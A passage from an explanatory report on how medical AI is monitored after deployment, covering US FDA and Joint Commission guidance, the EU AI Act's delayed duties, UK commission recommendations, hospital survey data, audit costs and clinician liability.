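Most gaps in monitoring arise where one party depends on another. The hospital can't retest the software after an update it wasn't told about, and the developer can't measure sensitivity without patient outcomes, which the hospital may be unwilling to share. Official reporting can also miss software errors. US manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but if a radiologist misses a cancer on a film that software labelled normal, it looks like her mistake, and nobody may think to report the software.

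### The United States: many questions, few duties

The FDA, which regulates medical devices, has so far mostly recommended monitoring rather than required it. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes nonbinding draft guidance in which the agency wrote that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published that September, asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real clinical use and what should trigger a closer evaluation. It also asked how organisations balance expert review against automated checks, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time. The last question is encouraging, because a regulator that looked only at the model would miss over-reliance. But the agency stated that the request was for discussion only and proposed no change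 in policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026 the FDA requested comment again, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. This paper isn't guidance either. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it covers monitoring both a manufacturer's product and the underlying general-purpose model, which another company may have built. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with competing views.

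Requiring less evidence before sale, as proposed, could get useful devices to patients sooner, and some faults appear only in wide use. But the evidence before sale is already limited. The analysis mentioned earlier, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), found that researchers had evaluated only three of the 1,357 authorised devices on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. If regulators ask for less evidence before sale, they need to be sure that someone will collect it later, and the survey figures below give little reason for that confidence.

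In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to its software, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is a reasonable way to handle software that improves often, but a hospital can't assume its software is unchanged just because the FDA has issued no new clearance. An update within the plan could introduce errors that local clinicians have not learned to expect, so a hospital's contract should require notice of every update.

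Many tools never reach the FDA because US law generally doesn't treat software that gives clinicians recommendations as a device if they can independently review the basis for them and so don't have to rely on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the FDA relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review. The exemption makes sense for a program that quotes a guideline and links to it, but the trials described earlier show clinicians accepting plenty of wrong advice that they were free to check. For a tool outside device regulation, the hospital may be the only organisation that tests whether clinicians check its recommendations.

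In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an alliance of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy, data security, staff training, checks for risk and bias, continuing quality monitoring, and confidential reporting of safety events. It also applies to tools the FDA doesn't regulate, which is its main advantage over device law. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary, and a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a certification scheme.

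### The European Union: firmer duties, later

The EU's AI Act gives developers and hospitals legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. They must also collect and analyse data on each system's performance for as long as it is in use. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and monitor the system. If it appears to present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the developer.

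The Act names automation bias and requires systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of it. But awareness may not achieve much, since in the mammogram experiments even a strong warning did not significantly reduce missed cancers when cancer was uncommon.

In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay these duties, and the change became law that summer. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* gives the new dates. The deadline for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in education or employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

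So August 2028 is the date for most medical AI. It applies to devices that an outside body must certify, as is the case for most diagnostic software. However, IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) notes that some medical devices may also fall on the list with the earlier date. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a likely example, since the list includes emergency triage. A hospital buying such a tool should ask which date the developer is working to.

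Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that could have exempted medical devices from most of these duties. The May agreement kept the devices subject to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, complains that lawmakers largely wasted almost two years in which they could have enabled countries to approve certifiers under the Act, and that a one-year extension doesn't make up for the lost time.

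European device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, so patients still have some protection during the delay. The delay mainly postpones the hospital's duties and the requirement to design for human oversight. Some systems may avoid the new rules for longer, because the Act generally covers systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly.

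### The United Kingdom: a plan without new law

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission to advise on AI in healthcare. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Britain collects reports of side effects and device problems through its Yellow Card scheme. Many clinicians don't know they can already use it to report faults in AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A low number of reports about AI is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

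The Commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026. Those summarised in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* include contracts that divide duties clearly between manufacturers and healthcare providers, change control plans like those in the US, better sharing of safety information, and staff training. According to the article, hospitals would have more work because they would have to collect performance data and respond to it.

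The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports. Stronger checks after sale are among the MHRA's ten priorities for the next year, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the law hasn't changed yet. For now, manufacturers must monitor their devices under existing rules, and a hospital's duties depend largely on its contracts and NHS requirements.

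### What hospitals say they do

The best figures on how much monitoring is done come from the American Hospital Association's survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI, such as a sepsis score, within their electronic records. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own patients, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated some after introducing them.

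These figures make monitoring look more thorough than it is because they include hospitals that checked only some of their models. A hospital that monitored one of its 20 models counts towards the 79%, but only 58% monitored most or all of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a share of 53.3% for a slightly wider group, which included hospitals whose models run outside the electronic record. In that group, 46.7% did all three kinds of check on most or all models, and 32.6% did none of the three on most or all models.

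The same distinction explains an apparent conflict with older results. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, summarises a *Health Affairs* analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. That analysis almost certainly counted only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models, since the 2023 figures on that basis are 63% and 44%. Everson and Nong, who worked on both papers, describe the earlier one as measuring which hospitals evaluated their models "consistently". If we also count hospitals that evaluated only some of their models, the 2023 figures are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The 74% that evaluated for bias in 2024 should therefore be compared with 73%, not 44%.

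On the stricter count there was real progress, with accuracy checks rising from 63% to 71% and bias checks from 44% to 57%.

All of this is self-reported, and nobody checked the answers. The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, with instructions to pass it to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, and about half the hospitals replied. The survey did not define "monitoring", so a hospital where someone glanced at a vendor's annual summary could give the same answer as one that ran control charts every week. It had no question about whether anyone tracked how clinicians respond to the software. Another 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" about monitoring, so only about 3% said outright that they did none. If the person who knows most about a hospital's technology doesn't know whether the hospital monitors its AI, the clinicians who use the AI probably don't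 know either.

Resources make a considerable difference, as the 2024 answers show.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Of those, monitored most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 80% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 62% |

The gap between independent hospitals and members of a group is twice the 12-percentage-point gap between small and large hospitals. A small hospital in a group can presumably use the group's analysts, while an independent one has to find its own or depend on the vendor. Nong points out in McDill's article that hospitals with fewer resources tend to buy products designed for patients who may be quite different from their own.

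It is also unclear who inside the hospital does the monitoring. Almost three quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Having several reviewers can help, but each may assume that another is checking the figures. One named person should therefore be responsible for reading them and have the power to switch the model off.

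Hospitals' use of generative AI has since grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. The 2024 figure of 31.5% covered only tools built into the electronic record, and use of those tools nearly doubled to 61% in 2025. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The paper gives no figures for monitoring, so we don't know whether monitoring grew as quickly.

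In the 2024 data, hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely than hospitals that did only one to be already using generative AI, rather than planning to use it within a year. Everson and colleagues think the hospitals that did all three may have been waiting for better evidence. Hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to be early users than those that did one, so less checking did not consistently go with earlier use.

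### The cost of doing it properly

The two Stanford audits mentioned earlier took 115 hours, or about 58 hours per model. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of 9.4 different uses. If each use needed a similar audit every year, the work would take about 540 hours, nearly a third of a full-time job. That seems manageable for a large hospital, but it covers only a yearly test. Reviewing 3,000 accepted outputs, the number department A needed for a reasonably precise error rate, would take another 250 hours at five minutes each, and a radiologist would have to review any scans.

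Auditing a model takes about as many hours at a hospital with 25 beds as at one with 800, but the smaller hospital has far fewer patients to benefit and too few events to learn much from. If every small hospital is told to monitor its own AI, it will therefore have little choice but to go without AI or monitor it badly.

Small hospitals could share the monitoring through a regional team or a registry like the American College of Radiology's. They could also leave more of it to the developer, who can spread the cost over hundreds of customers. But a developer has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results favorably, so an outside body should at least see the data. Each hospital would still have to report local changes, such as a new laboratory, that nobody else can know about.

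### Who gets blamed?

AI can't be sued, so when it contributes to an injury, the blame has to fall on people or organisations. There is no settled view on how to divide it. In every group that responded to the British call for evidence, between 77% and 88% thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, quotes the Commission's warning that liability must not create "excessive fear among clinicians or provider organisations".

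Clinicians have some reason to fear being found at fault. In a 2026 experiment, 282 people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged. About 75% decided she had breached her duty to the patient when she had read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of her, compared with 53% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. If the participants were split evenly between the two versions, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

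The patient suffered the same miss in both versions, so the jurors must have been judging how the radiologist worked. Her first reading seems to have persuaded some of them that she had used her own judgement before disagreeing with the machine, but more than half still found against her. Disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right is legally dangerous, and a radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on flags she believes are false.

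That caution can lead to needless tests for patients. In the screening example near the start, a radiologist who protected herself by recalling every flagged woman would never have to explain why she had dismissed a flag, but about 99 healthy women in every 1,000 screened would come back for tests.

Double reading is safer for staff in court, but it may not be safer for patients. It takes longer, and the veterinary radiologists who committed to a first reading rarely changed it when the software disagreed. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its staff might therefore find that they dismiss more of the software's correct flags.

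The participants in the experiment read about an invented case. They did not sit through a trial with expert witnesses on both sides, or deliberate at length as a jury. In a real case, the patient would also have to show that the breach caused the harm. The experiment did not cover a doctor who follows an AI that is wrong. That case would be worth testing, because if jurors forgave such a doctor more readily, the law would be encouraging over-reliance.

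### Can clinicians fairly be the main safeguard?

Much of this system relies on the clinician. The US exemption depends on her ability to review a recommendation, the AI Act requires a person who can override the machine, and respondents to the British call for evidence insisted on keeping human oversight. This is reasonable because she can examine the patient, may know something that isn't in the record, and can stop a bad decision before it does harm, which a quarterly report cannot do. She may also take more care over a decision she has to answer for.

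We can fairly hold a clinician responsible only for errors she had a real chance of catching. If a language model recommends penicillin for a patient whose allergy is on the same screen, she should notice, and she is partly to blame if she doesn't. But we can't expect her to notice that a sepsis alert has begun to miss more dialysis patients than it did last year. She also doesn't choose the software, set its threshold or decide how many patients she sees in a morning. A hospital that gives a radiologist two minutes to check a film that takes five to read properly has accepted that she will miss some errors.

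Some clinicians might stop checking AI outputs if hospitals and developers carried more of the blame for errors. That risk seems smaller than the risk under the present arrangement, in which an organisation can skip monitoring and still blame the doctor who signed the report. Clinicians would also remain answerable for ignoring evidence available to them.

A fairer division would make the developer responsible for the model and for announcing changes to it. The hospital would be responsible for showing, with figures from its own wards, that its clinicians have the time and information to catch the errors it expects them to catch. If an audit finds that they catch 48 of 480 errors, as in department B, the hospital can't keep calling their review a safeguard. It has to change how they work, add a second check or stop using the software for those patients.
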